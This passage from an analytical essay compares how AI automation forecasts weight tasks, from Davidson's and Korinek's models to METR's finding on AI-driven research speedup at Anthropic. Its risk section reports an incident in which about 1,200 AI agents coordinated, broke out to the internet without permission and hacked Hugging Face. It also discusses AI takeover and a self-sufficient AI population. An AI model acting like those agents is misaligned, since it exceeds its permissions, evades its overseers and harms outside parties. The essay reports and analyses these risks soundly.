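Without feedback, the new weights bring the 20% date forward by two years and the 50% date by 15 months, but don't change the 100% date. With feedback, full automation also comes a year earlier, because AI does more of the research before then. The time from 20% to 100% still lengthens, from 3.2 years to four. Davidson found the same pattern in the full model. If the requirement for full automation stays fixed, a wider gap makes takeoff slower but still brings its end forward.

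That earlier finish is credible only if the new weights describe production and research better than the old ones. Running the model once and then reporting the results by task count changes only the 20% date. Using O\*NET counts in the equations for output would be a mistake, because investment would then depend on how finely an editor had divided the task list.

In US data, the exposed share of work is about ten percentage points higher when weighted by wages than by hours. On the original line, ten points correspond to roughly a threefold increase in compute, or one year without feedback. Training requirements matter much more. When Davidson lowered the median requirement from about 10³⁶ to 10³¹ FLOP, the median date for full automation became ten years earlier.

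The weights may have had even less influence on the estimate. Davidson's arguments for a 10,000-fold gap included the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3, which took about 300 times as much training compute, and the relationship between brain size and intelligence, which suggested a gap of only about 100-fold. None of these arguments is based on a list of tasks and their values. So although "20%, weighted by 2020 economic value" is a precise definition, the estimate of how capable AI would have to be to meet it is a rough guess.

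### Why the weights stay at 2020 values

Fixing the weights makes it easy to put a dollar value on the milestone. World output was about $100 trillion, and about half of it paid for labor, so automating 20% of that labor would be worth roughly $10 trillion a year.

It also stops automated tasks from losing weight as they get cheaper. With an elasticity of 0.5, recalculating the weights at current prices would change the automated share like this:

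| Automated share at 2020 values | Current share if automated work is 10 times cheaper | Current share if it is 100 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7% | 2% |
| 50% | 24% | 9% |
| 90% | 74% | 47% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

If automated work became 100 times cheaper than other work, the current share would reach 20% only after AI had automated 71% of tasks, weighted by their 2020 value. In the simplified model without feedback, that would delay the 20% milestone by about five years. The delay would come entirely from AI being cheap, so it would be wrong to report it as slower progress.

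Old task weights become outdated. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* suggests that we may have automated over 80% of the cognitive tasks people did in 1700, when most people worked in agriculture. The machines that did this were far from able to do the rest. An 80% threshold based on the task weights of 1700 could therefore have been met without anything resembling AGI.

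Base-year weights are therefore best for forecasts over a decade or two. The exact base year matters little (the post uses 2022 rather than 2020) as long as it comes before AI takes over much of the work.

### GATE gives every task the same weight

*GATE* (2025) describes a later model from Epoch AI that borrows Davidson's rule for automation. If *C* is effective compute, the automated share is:

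share = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × log(C/C₀) / log(T/C₀)

Here *f₀* is the share automated at the start, *C₀* is the compute at which that share begins to rise, and *T* is the compute needed for full automation. The formula gives the same straight line on a logarithmic scale as in the worked example, but with a different starting share.

The model's tasks form a continuous line of length one. Each contributes to output in the same way and starts with the same amount of labor, so a share of tasks in the model is a share of working time as well as a share of the count. A share of the real O\*NET task count is not a share of working time, and using it for *f₀* would be misleading. Epoch AI instead based *f₀* on spending, setting it so that spending on computing in the model matches its actual share of GDP.

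The feedback in *GATE* is narrower than in Davidson's model. Automation raises output, and some of that output pays for better chips and algorithms, but AI doesn't raise general productivity by doing research. *GATE* acknowledges that this could make its growth estimates too conservative. Other assumptions could make them too high. A single planner invests for the benefit of the whole economy, knows in advance how compute will translate into automation, and never runs short of training data. Optional settings weaken the first two assumptions.

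For task weighting, the model's bigger weakness is that it places all work on one scale of difficulty. Economic incentives can change when AI automates a task, but not the order in which it automates tasks. Epoch AI left out the distinction between physical and cognitive tasks partly because nobody had good measurements of the relative economic value of physical work. A single straight line can't represent what would happen if robots lagged far behind software, because the share of tasks automated would rise quickly, stall, and then rise again.

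GATE is a tool for exploring scenarios, so users can set the requirement for full automation. Any date it produces depends heavily on this setting.

### A curve that does the work of weights

Korinek and Suh also order tasks by complexity, meaning the amount of computation a machine needs to do them. Adding numbers needs very little, while walking over uneven ground needs a great deal, though people find it easy. Their curve Φ gives the share of tasks at or below each level of complexity. A forecaster who thinks complex tasks deserve more weight would make Φ rise later.

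For their scenarios with full automation, they use this curve:

Φ = 1 − (1 − x)^β

The variable *x* is how far AI has moved along a logarithmic scale from the easiest human task (0) to the hardest (1). Korinek and Suh set β to 1, which spreads the work evenly. A higher β puts more of the weight on easy tasks, and a lower one puts more on hard tasks:

| β | Automated share when AI is halfway along the scale | Position on the scale when the share reaches 91% |
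|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29% | 99% |
| 1 | 50% | 91% |
| 2 | 75% | 70% |

Every version reaches 100% at the same time, but the weights still matter because wages in this model can collapse before then. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, the economy has ten units of capital for each unit of labor. Once AI can do 91% of the work, labor is no longer scarce and earns only what capital earns.

Suppose AI takes 50 years to cross the whole scale, roughly the pace in the paper's 20-year scenario, which starts with 61% of tasks already automated. If the amount of capital stays fixed, wages hit bottom after 35 years with β at 2, after 45 years with β at 1, and after nearly 50 with β at 0.5. Two people who agree on when AI will be able to do everything could therefore disagree by nearly 15 years about when wages hit bottom, because they assume different values of β.

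Korinek and Suh address the problem of new tasks by arguing that new jobs only recombine very small tasks that already existed. Prompt engineering, for example, consists of deciding what you want, writing a request, reading the result and judging it. This argument supports keeping the list of tasks fixed, but not their weights. If millions of people start checking the output of AI systems, judging text becomes a larger part of human work even though the task isn't new.

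The model also uses one curve for research and another for ordinary production. Neither curve comes from data on real tasks. The 20-year and five-year dates are Hinton's, so the model isn't independent evidence for them.

### Newer models

*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) challenges ordering tasks by compute. In its model, AI needs data from a task to become good at it, and doing the task generates more data. Data from one task can also help with others. Automation can therefore be fast in some areas and slow in others, depending on how the tasks are connected. A task with a large economic weight might be automated early because many people do it and leave records, in which case *w* and *a* in the automated share wouldn't be independent.

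The effect of research feedback is still in dispute. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts Jones and Tonetti's model, in which bottlenecks slow growth, with a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues, in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if AI automates tasks fast enough. The speed at which the share of automated tasks rises therefore matters, as well as its final level.

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, take a more cautious approach. Their paper for the Anthropic Institute sets out three scenarios for the US up to 2030, without probabilities and without a date for full automation. They weight tasks by their share of spending in 2024, which they chose as the last year before the use of language models spread. They then assume how much work AI will affect and how widely people will use it:

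| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those tasks' instances done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all task instances done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| AI-assisted instances that AI does outright | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

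Weights based on current spending would also understate AI's effect here. In the extreme scenario, AI cuts the cost of an affected instance by 55%. With an elasticity of 0.5, its share of spending falls by about a third, not counting any change in the price of capital.

Korinek and colleagues define their task weights by pay, but their mid-2026 figure, that AI affected 14% of tasks, comes from Anthropic's observed exposure, which uses working time. The two weightings agree in the model because all workers start with the same wage. If the ratio of wages to hours for cognitive tasks in Bouquet and Sheffi's data applies here, the 14% should be nearer 16%, a small correction compared with the range of assumptions for 2030.

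The team also surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026, using much cruder weights. Respondents said which of eight tasks AI would be able to do by 2030, from writing routine business emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. Each task counts equally, so each adds about seven points to the share of the economy's work that AI affects. The median respondent expected six of the eight, which gives 44%. Routine emails surely take up more of the economy than Nobel-level discoveries do, so the 44% reflects how capable people expect AI to be rather than a forecast of a wage share.

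Research feedback has little effect in these scenarios. Even in the extreme one, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger in 2030 than it would be without AI. Korinek and colleagues treat this as a likely lower bound, because better ideas in their model don't lead to better AI. Any acceleration from AI improving itself has to be included in the assumed productivity gains.

### How the dates have fared

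Davidson's median of 2043 can't be tested yet, but progress toward his earlier milestone, when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, can be checked roughly. Subtracting his median takeoff time from his median date puts that milestone at around 2040. In 2023, he judged from the size of the AI market that AI could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks.

By mid-2026, the 14% of tasks that AI affected made up about 22% of the work in cognitive occupations. AI only assists with some of that work. If it could readily automate half of the 22%, the automatable share would be 11%. That is well past the 6% at which investors were expected to take notice, and more than halfway to the milestone 14 years before 2040. The 2040 date therefore looks too late. The version with lower training requirements, which implies about 2032, looks more accurate.

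This test is imperfect because the use of AI at work is only a rough guide to what AI could readily automate. The post about the draft also said AGI by 2030 was unlikely. That prediction is much less safe now that the best models can finish software tasks that take a person a working week.

Actual use has moved more slowly. Korinek and colleagues estimate that people used AI on only about 10% of the instances of affected tasks in mid-2026, or 1.4% of all work. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* anticipated such a lag. Its guess was that AI would go from being able to do 20% of tasks to 100% in about three years, but that deploying it across the economy would take about ten, provided the AI was safe.

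Korinek and Suh's five-year scenario describes the economy poorly so far. Counting from its publication in March 2024, wages should collapse in about early 2027, yet as of September 2026, AI's effects on the US labor market were still fairly muted. But the model assumes that firms adopt AI as soon as it is capable and worthwhile, so the muted effects are better evidence against instant adoption than against AI being able to do everything by 2029.

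The three 2026 scenarios start from the same mid-2026 figures and diverge almost entirely after 2027, so they will be hard to tell apart until then.

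## Forecasts that count only AI research tasks

Some forecasters ask only when AI will be able to do the work of an AI company's own researchers. They give no weight to accounting, nursing or any other work, even though those researchers' work is a tiny part of the economy.

Some forecasters count only AI research tasks because automating them could start an intelligence explosion, in which better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI. The resulting systems might learn to do legal work or plumbing years sooner than expected from current trends.

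The weaker part of the argument is the claim that the rest will follow quickly. Two researchers disagree about this in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo gives more than even odds that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil puts the chance at around 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

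### Three milestones

Kokotajlo belongs to the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. Its forecasts use three milestones:

| Milestone | When it arrives | Tasks that count |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | The leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI | All AI research, including the choice of what to study |
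| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | All cognitive work |

The coding and research milestones each compare a team of AI systems with a team of people. They have no task list or required percentage, so AI could fail at some research tasks and still reach the milestone by being much faster at the others. How much a task matters depends on how much doing it badly would hurt the company.

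TED-AI covers the work of lawyers and accountants too, so it is no longer a research-only milestone. The project has also described it as AI that can automate "all white-collar work", which is stricter than "virtually all cognitive tasks".

Small differences in such definitions can change forecasts a lot. Cotra (2026) warns in *Six milestones for AI automation* that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, a new definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. Cotra defines full automation as the point at which firing all the technical staff would slow the leading company's progress by less than 25%. Suppose the best human researchers without AI work at a speed of 1, AI alone works at 2, and the company's staff and AI together work at 4. The Superhuman AI Researcher has arrived, because AI alone is faster than the best humans. But firing the staff would slow progress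 by 50%, so the company has not reached full automation by Cotra's definition.

### From spring to November 2026

The project's dates moved a long way in 2026. The table gives medians, except in the last row, where all the forecasters consider 2027 likely:

| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland | Brendan Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the spring update | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
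| Spring | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
| August | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| November | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |

The November shift is larger than it looks because that row uses the harder milestone. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Lifland did not expect even an Automated Coder until 2030.

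AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) relied on METR's time horizons. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one. At his estimated doubling time of four months, that change alone brings his forecast for the Automated Coder forward by about six months. Nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would require, or whether any horizon would be enough.

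By August the group preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, assume that the uplift minus one grows exponentially:

months until Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 now, 20 needed and a doubling time of five months. That is 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. The current uplift is the shakiest input, and the available measurements disagree badly:

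| Uplift in August 2026 | Basis | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of a METR study | Spring 2030 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | May 2028 |
| 4 | Anthropic staff survey from April | September 2027 |

METR thinks its study was biased downward, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The staff survey is probably biased upward. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and question framing.

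The project also tracks how fast events are moving compared with *AI 2027*. Early in 2026, it put the pace at about 65% of the scenario's. The blog Second Thoughts objected that this figure mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data center construction, while uplift was at only 17% of the predicted level. This criticism of the weighting was fair, because uplift is the part of the score closest to automated research. By November, though, uplift had become the group's main reason for expecting AI sooner.

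### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) changed the group's mind. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay them but gave them free use of its models.

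METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR also considered 1.3 or 3 times plausible. The estimate comes partly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

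METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration.

Measuring the pace of progress avoids having to list and weight research tasks, but the index still weights them implicitly. The finding covers only well-specified tasks with clear answers, so open-ended work gets no weight. If Anthropic's models were improving no faster than before at open-ended work, this measure wouldn't show it.

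The figure also depends on which models METR includes, and it falls from 1.9 to 1.4 with models from all developers. The difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If 1.4 is right and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.3. That is the top of the range the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for 2026, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; "RSI" is recursive self-improvement). The assessment would then be much less surprising.

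Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the reasons for the 80%. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's public and private estimates were at least similar. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that in August Anthropic publicly put the speedup below a factor of two. The private version of the same report had a central estimate just under two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators.

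### How much faster the researchers must be

Doubling the pace of AI progress requires far more than doubling researchers' speed. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reasons backwards from METR's result. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

AI progress comes from better software and from more training compute. If each contributed half of past progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If software contributed two thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

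Better software requires both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power is fixed, the pace of software progress rises only with the square root of labor. Doubling or tripling that pace therefore takes four to nine times as much labor. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so researchers must keep getting faster just to hold the new pace. Cotra roughly estimates that Anthropic's researchers must now be working about ten times as fast as they would without AI. Staff have informally reported a speedup of about 12 times.

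Other estimates of the labor speedup needed to double progress vary widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a guess of about 5x, and puts the AI Futures Project's model at around 8x. Anthropic had suggested that doubling progress would take about ten times the uplift it was then observing, or roughly 40x. Redwood Research was very skeptical of that figure, and METR's later finding makes it look even less plausible. If doubling progress took a 40x speedup, the staff would have to be underestimating their own speedup by more than two thirds.

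### Six routes to 2027

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, turned METR's result into an AI-driven speedup of 1.7. (Adding 80% of the extra 0.9 to the original pace gives the same figure.) They then estimated the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways:

| Method | What it extends or assumes | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's judgment about which research to pursue keeps improving at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
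| Labor uplift | The speedup that staff report keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | The share of Anthropic's research work at each level of automation keeps rising | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | Each further point on the capabilities index adds more speedup than the last | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | Better software alone is enough to set off an intelligence explosion | 2027 |
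| Filtered AI Futures Model | Only runs of the model that match METR's result count | February 2027 |

The six dates agree quite well, but they are far from independent evidence. Most depend on METR's assessment, Anthropic's staff surveys or Anthropic's own ratings of its work. If those sources exaggerate the speedup, several dates will be wrong in the same direction. The toy model assumes the feedback loop whose strength is in dispute, so its agreement with the others adds little evidence.

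The February 2027 date deserves the least trust. Before METR's assessment, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup as large as 1.7 by November 2026, so the filter keeps only a small set of extreme runs. In the typical remaining run, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026. When something this unlikely under a model happens, the model may be wrong, and if it is, the few runs that match aren't much of a guide. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason the model had failed but reached no strong conclusion. The date also becomes later if the runs must match a speedup of 1.2 in May as well.

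All things considered, every forecaster thinks a Superhuman AI Researcher is likely in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development much. Their estimates of the chance of TED-AI before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. At least one of them therefore thinks AI will probably take over AI research in 2027 without matching experts at nearly all other cognitive work that year. Even among these forecasters, counting only research tasks can give a different answer from counting all cognitive work.

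### Making a list of research tasks

The extrapolation of automation levels is the only one of the six that starts from a list of tasks. O\*NET isn't detailed enough for this. Its closest occupation, "Computer and Information Research Scientists", has 15 tasks. The first, "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", could describe nearly everything an AI researcher does, so a forecaster using this list would have to mark almost the whole job as automated or not automated as a single item.

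Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a list of over sixty tasks in six categories. The "Run" category, for example, covers monitoring training runs, maintaining the hardware and keeping AI services working for customers. Epoch AI rated each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it:

| Level | Role of AI |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Marginal, such as looking things up |
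| 2 | Assists, while a person does most of the work and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates, doing large chunks under close direction |
| 4 | Leads, doing most of the task from a general request while a person supervises and approves |
| 5 | Autonomous, with little or no human involvement |

Epoch AI split a task whenever its parts might become automatable at very different times, to avoid combining easy and hard work in one large task. It also made finer divisions among tasks that need research taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a new training method, because people disagree most about those.

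That is sensible for a list meant to track disagreement, but in a simple average the extra divisions would make research look less automated. Epoch AI doesn't offer the average as a forecast. It says someone would first have to work out which tasks AI must automate to start an intelligence explosion. Some human tasks might become unnecessary. For instance, AIs doing research may not need to write each other summary memos.

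### What "Claude leads 26%" measures

In September 2026, Anthropic used the same scale to rate its own work in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. In August, Claude "led" about 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. Over 90% of the work was at the level of collaboration or higher, but Claude did none of it fully autonomously.

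IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and arranged them in a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them in the most detailed tier. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level, so Claude did much of the grading of its own contribution.

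IT之家 explains the list and the ratings, but not how much each category counts toward the 26%. If all 378 detailed categories count equally, Claude leads about 98 of them, and the share depends on how finely Anthropic divided the work. If each category is weighted by how often it appears in the records, small, frequent jobs get most of the weight, and the 26% is still not a share of researchers' time.

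Counting by frequency could also make automation seem to spread when it hasn't. Suppose Claude leads 10 of every 100 pieces of work, all 10 of them routine data analyses. Because these analyses now take little effort, researchers request four times as many. Claude then leads 40 of 130 pieces, or 31%, without being able to do anything new. The rise from under 1% to 26% is probably too large for this to explain all of it, but it could explain some.

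Using task weights from July 2026 also affects what "speedup" means. Suppose Claude leads 26% of the work and makes people 20 times as fast at it, collaborates on 64% and makes them four times as fast, and doesn't help with the other 10%. If those percentages are shares of working time before AI, the old mix of work now takes 27% as long, a speedup of 3.7. If they are shares of working time today, the current mix would have taken 7.9 times as long without AI.

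People who say AI makes them 12 times as fast probably have something closer to the second calculation in mind. That calculation includes a lot of work that nobody would have bothered to do by hand, so it overstates how much faster research is getting done. People may therefore be honestly reporting a 12-fold speedup that is too high to use in Cotra's calculation.

### Extrapolating from 26%

Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, who expects Claude to be leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and close to fully automating it by the end of that year. If the share was 1% in February, a straight line through the two figures reaches 90% in late 2027, while an S-shaped curve reaches it early that year.

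Neither curve gives a date for a Superhuman AI Researcher. When Claude leads a task, a person still supervises it, corrects its course and approves the result. A company where Claude led 100% of the work might still be unable to function without its researchers. The share of work at level 5, the relevant level, was zero in August, so there is no trend to extend. Todd and the AI Futures Project have to assume that work moves from level 4 to level 5 about as smoothly as it moved from 3 to 4. It might, but supervision and approval are the parts that depend on judgment.

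### Do the last tasks set the pace?

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the bottleneck as Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code. Research as a whole could develop a similar bottleneck if AI writes the code, runs the experiments and analyzes the results while people still choose what to study.

Suppose that choice takes up 5% of researchers' time and AI does everything else instantly. Researchers could then spend all their time choosing and get through 20 times as many projects. By Cotra's square-root rule, software would improve about 4.5 times as fast. If software and compute each used to contribute half of AI progress, overall progress would be about 2.7 times as fast, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. AI progress could therefore speed up considerably even if the company still needed its researchers.

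The bottleneck could be tighter than this because a company has limited computing power for experiments. If AI can propose and code 20 times as many experiments but the company can run only a few more than before, most of the benefit has to come from choosing better ones. Good judgment would then count for far more than 5% of the work, even if it took only 5% of researchers' time.

Evidence about AI's judgment is thin and mixed. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis. However, models failed to design useful evaluations for METR, which suggests that judgment may be a bottleneck. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that when results are cheap and easy to check, AI can complete software tasks about 20 times as long as those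 it can complete in METR's suite. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, the length AI can manage is two or three times shorter than in METR's suite.

That contrast is a reason to doubt that AI will soon choose research directions well. A program can check a speed improvement in minutes, but it may take months to learn whether a new training method was worth pursuing. However, Redwood Research doesn't see the gap on internal tasks growing quickly. If AI keeps improving at those tasks at the same rate as on METR's suite, a gap of a factor of two or three puts it only one or two doublings behind.

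*When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, concludes that existing evidence isn't good enough to forecast how automated AI research will develop, and that it may be hard to detect an intelligence explosion in advance or rule one out. That seems right about the date of full automation, but the evidence that AI already speeds up research is stronger and doesn't depend on AI taking over the last few tasks. METR criticized Anthropic's February risk report for missing the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

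METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold, although they posed little catastrophic risk. If people are still choosing what Anthropic studies at the end of 2027, the forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher may be wrong even if AI improved several times as fast that year as it used to.

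## Which weighting suits which risk

To choose weights for a risk, it helps to ask how much the risk grows when AI learns one more task. If AI learns to run payrolls, the harm to workers grows with the number of payroll clerks. If it learns to break into computer networks, the danger barely depends on how many people do that for a living. If it learns to run a chip factory but not to repair the machines, the factory still needs people.

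| Harm | Tasks that count | Early warning | Late warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost jobs | All paid work, by workers or hours | Time-weighted exposure | Employment figures |
| Lost wages and tax revenue | All paid work, by wages or tax paid | Wage-weighted exposure | Pay and tax receipts |
| Runaway AI research | AI research only | Tests on research tasks | Economic growth |
| Biological or cyber attacks | Steps that attackers can't manage without help | Tests of AI, then trials with people | Attacks |
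| AI that can run an economy without people | Every necessary task, including physical ones | How many people AI production still needs | A whole industry running without people |

### Lost jobs, wages and taxes

Hours are a good weight for estimating how much work could disappear, but they don't show how many people will lose their jobs. If AI takes over a fifth of the hours in an office, the employer could dismiss a fifth of the staff, give everyone a shorter week or find more work for them.

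Exposure can give an early warning because it doesn't depend on employers already using AI. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) uses exposure to track anticipated effects and adoption to track what firms have deployed. It needs both because a firm might cut hiring before it deploys any AI.

Employment figures come later and are hard to interpret. *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that a Yale Budget Lab analysis from October 14, 2026 found no clear link between AI use and employment. Less than three weeks later, *There Are Now Growing Signs That AI Is Hurting Employment* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that AI did seem to be affecting the labor market, though less than one might expect. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes a study in which job postings fell more in occupations exposed to AI. But the fall began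 in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and the researchers thought rising interest rates explained the timing better. Exposure ratings had identified many of these occupations by 2023, though they couldn't be used to predict how many jobs would be lost or when.

Wages are the obvious weight for measuring lost wage income. A finance ministry might instead weight jobs by the tax they bring in. Suppose AI replaces either 100 clerks who earn $40,000 a year each or 100 analysts who earn $160,000, and income tax takes 10% of a clerk's pay and 25% of an analyst's. The two losses are equal if weighted by number of workers. The analysts' loss is four times as large if weighted by wages, and ten times as large if weighted by tax, at $4 million a year compared with $400,000. Higher taxes on company profits could offset some of the lost revenue, but tax weights don't account for this.

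### Runaway AI research

Weighting tasks by wages gives AI research very little weight, because even research and development (R&D) as a whole accounts for only about 5% of US spending on labor, according to Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*.

Tests on research tasks should give the earliest warning, because AI can usually do a task before a company relies on AI to do it. CSET treats information about how AI companies use their own systems as a trailing indicator. Hiring could trail even further, since a company might sideline its researchers before it changes whom it employs. CSET also thinks AI research could accelerate enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems start operating outside the company, in which case a warning from economic growth would come too late.

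Another option is to measure the feedback itself, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) do in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* by estimating how much each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises the productivity of AI research. They calculate that progress could keep accelerating without more staff or computing power if each point added at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has added 9% since coding agents launched, although the figure has been rising. Over ten points, research would become 2.4 times as productive at 9% per point and four times as productive at 15%.

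Like METR's estimate for Anthropic, this measure doesn't need a list of tasks, but it relies on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, and those reports differ widely.

### Biological and cyber attacks

For misuse, a forecast should give weight only to tasks that keep an attacker from carrying out an attack. AI help adds little danger on tasks the attacker can already do, and help with every other step may not be enough if one remains out of reach.

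*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on biology tasks. One group could use leading AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group. The difference wasn't statistically significant.

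At the time, AI models were already beating experts on some written biology tests. Those tests gave an early warning, but they greatly overstated how much the models would help a novice in a laboratory. The trial is better evidence about the harm itself, but only nine people finished the core tasks, so it can't rule out a substantial effect in either direction. It was also published six months after the last session, and the models it tested are now well over a year old. The result is therefore weak reassurance about the models of late 2026.

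Tests of cyberattacks can be more realistic, because most of an attack takes place on computers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 AI agents cybersecurity tests to complete separately. The agents coordinated with one another, got onto the internet without permission and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An index of wages or hours would not have captured this, because it could happen without anyone losing a job.

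The danger also depends on what defenders can do. Chan and colleagues point out that a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to people one at a time. If AI speeds up the design of both viruses and vaccines, defenders could still fall behind. A misuse forecast should therefore include a date for the main defensive tasks, some of which are physical.

### An economy without people

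In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposes a milestone called a self-sufficient AI population, meaning AI systems that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. They would have to maintain power stations, mine quartz, make chips and construct buildings, as well as do all the cognitive work. Cotra connects the milestone to extinction, because AI systems that killed everyone before they were self-sufficient would eventually shut down too.

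For this harm, adding up weights is the wrong calculation. The ability of AI to run the whole chain depends on the task it does worst:

readiness of the chain = the lowest readiness of any necessary task

Suppose AI scores 0.9 at designing chips, 0.8 at making them and 0.1 at repairing power lines. The average is 0.6, but the chain scores 0.1 because it needs all three. *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* (2026) scores each O\*NET task by its least automatable step, then averages the tasks in an occupation, weighted by importance. Averaging may be reasonable for estimating disruption to a job, but an estimate of self-sufficiency has to use the lowest score across tasks as well.

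As with Restrepo's bottleneck work, the wage-weighted share matters little here. People could still be doing most of the teaching, nursing and hairdressing, but an economy without people would not need that work.

Waiting for a whole industry to run without people would give very little warning. In another Planned Obsolescence post, Cotra observes that removing all the people from any major sector has always cut its output by 100%. That figure stays at 100% until machines can just barely run the sector alone, and nobody is likely to test this at that point. In the Asterisk interview *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra suggests earlier milestones, such as how many people a given population of AI systems needs and how much expertise those people must have. A chip factory that goes from 1,000 skilled technicians to 50 people following an AI system's instructions depends much less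 on human labor and expertise, even though removing the 50 would still stop production.

In January 2026, Cotra thought self-sufficiency was more likely than not within ten years. Other kinds of AI takeover could come sooner, because AI systems might control the world while still depending on people for physical work. Self-sufficiency would be a dangerously late milestone for anyone trying to prevent such a takeover.

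### Is research the right thing to watch?

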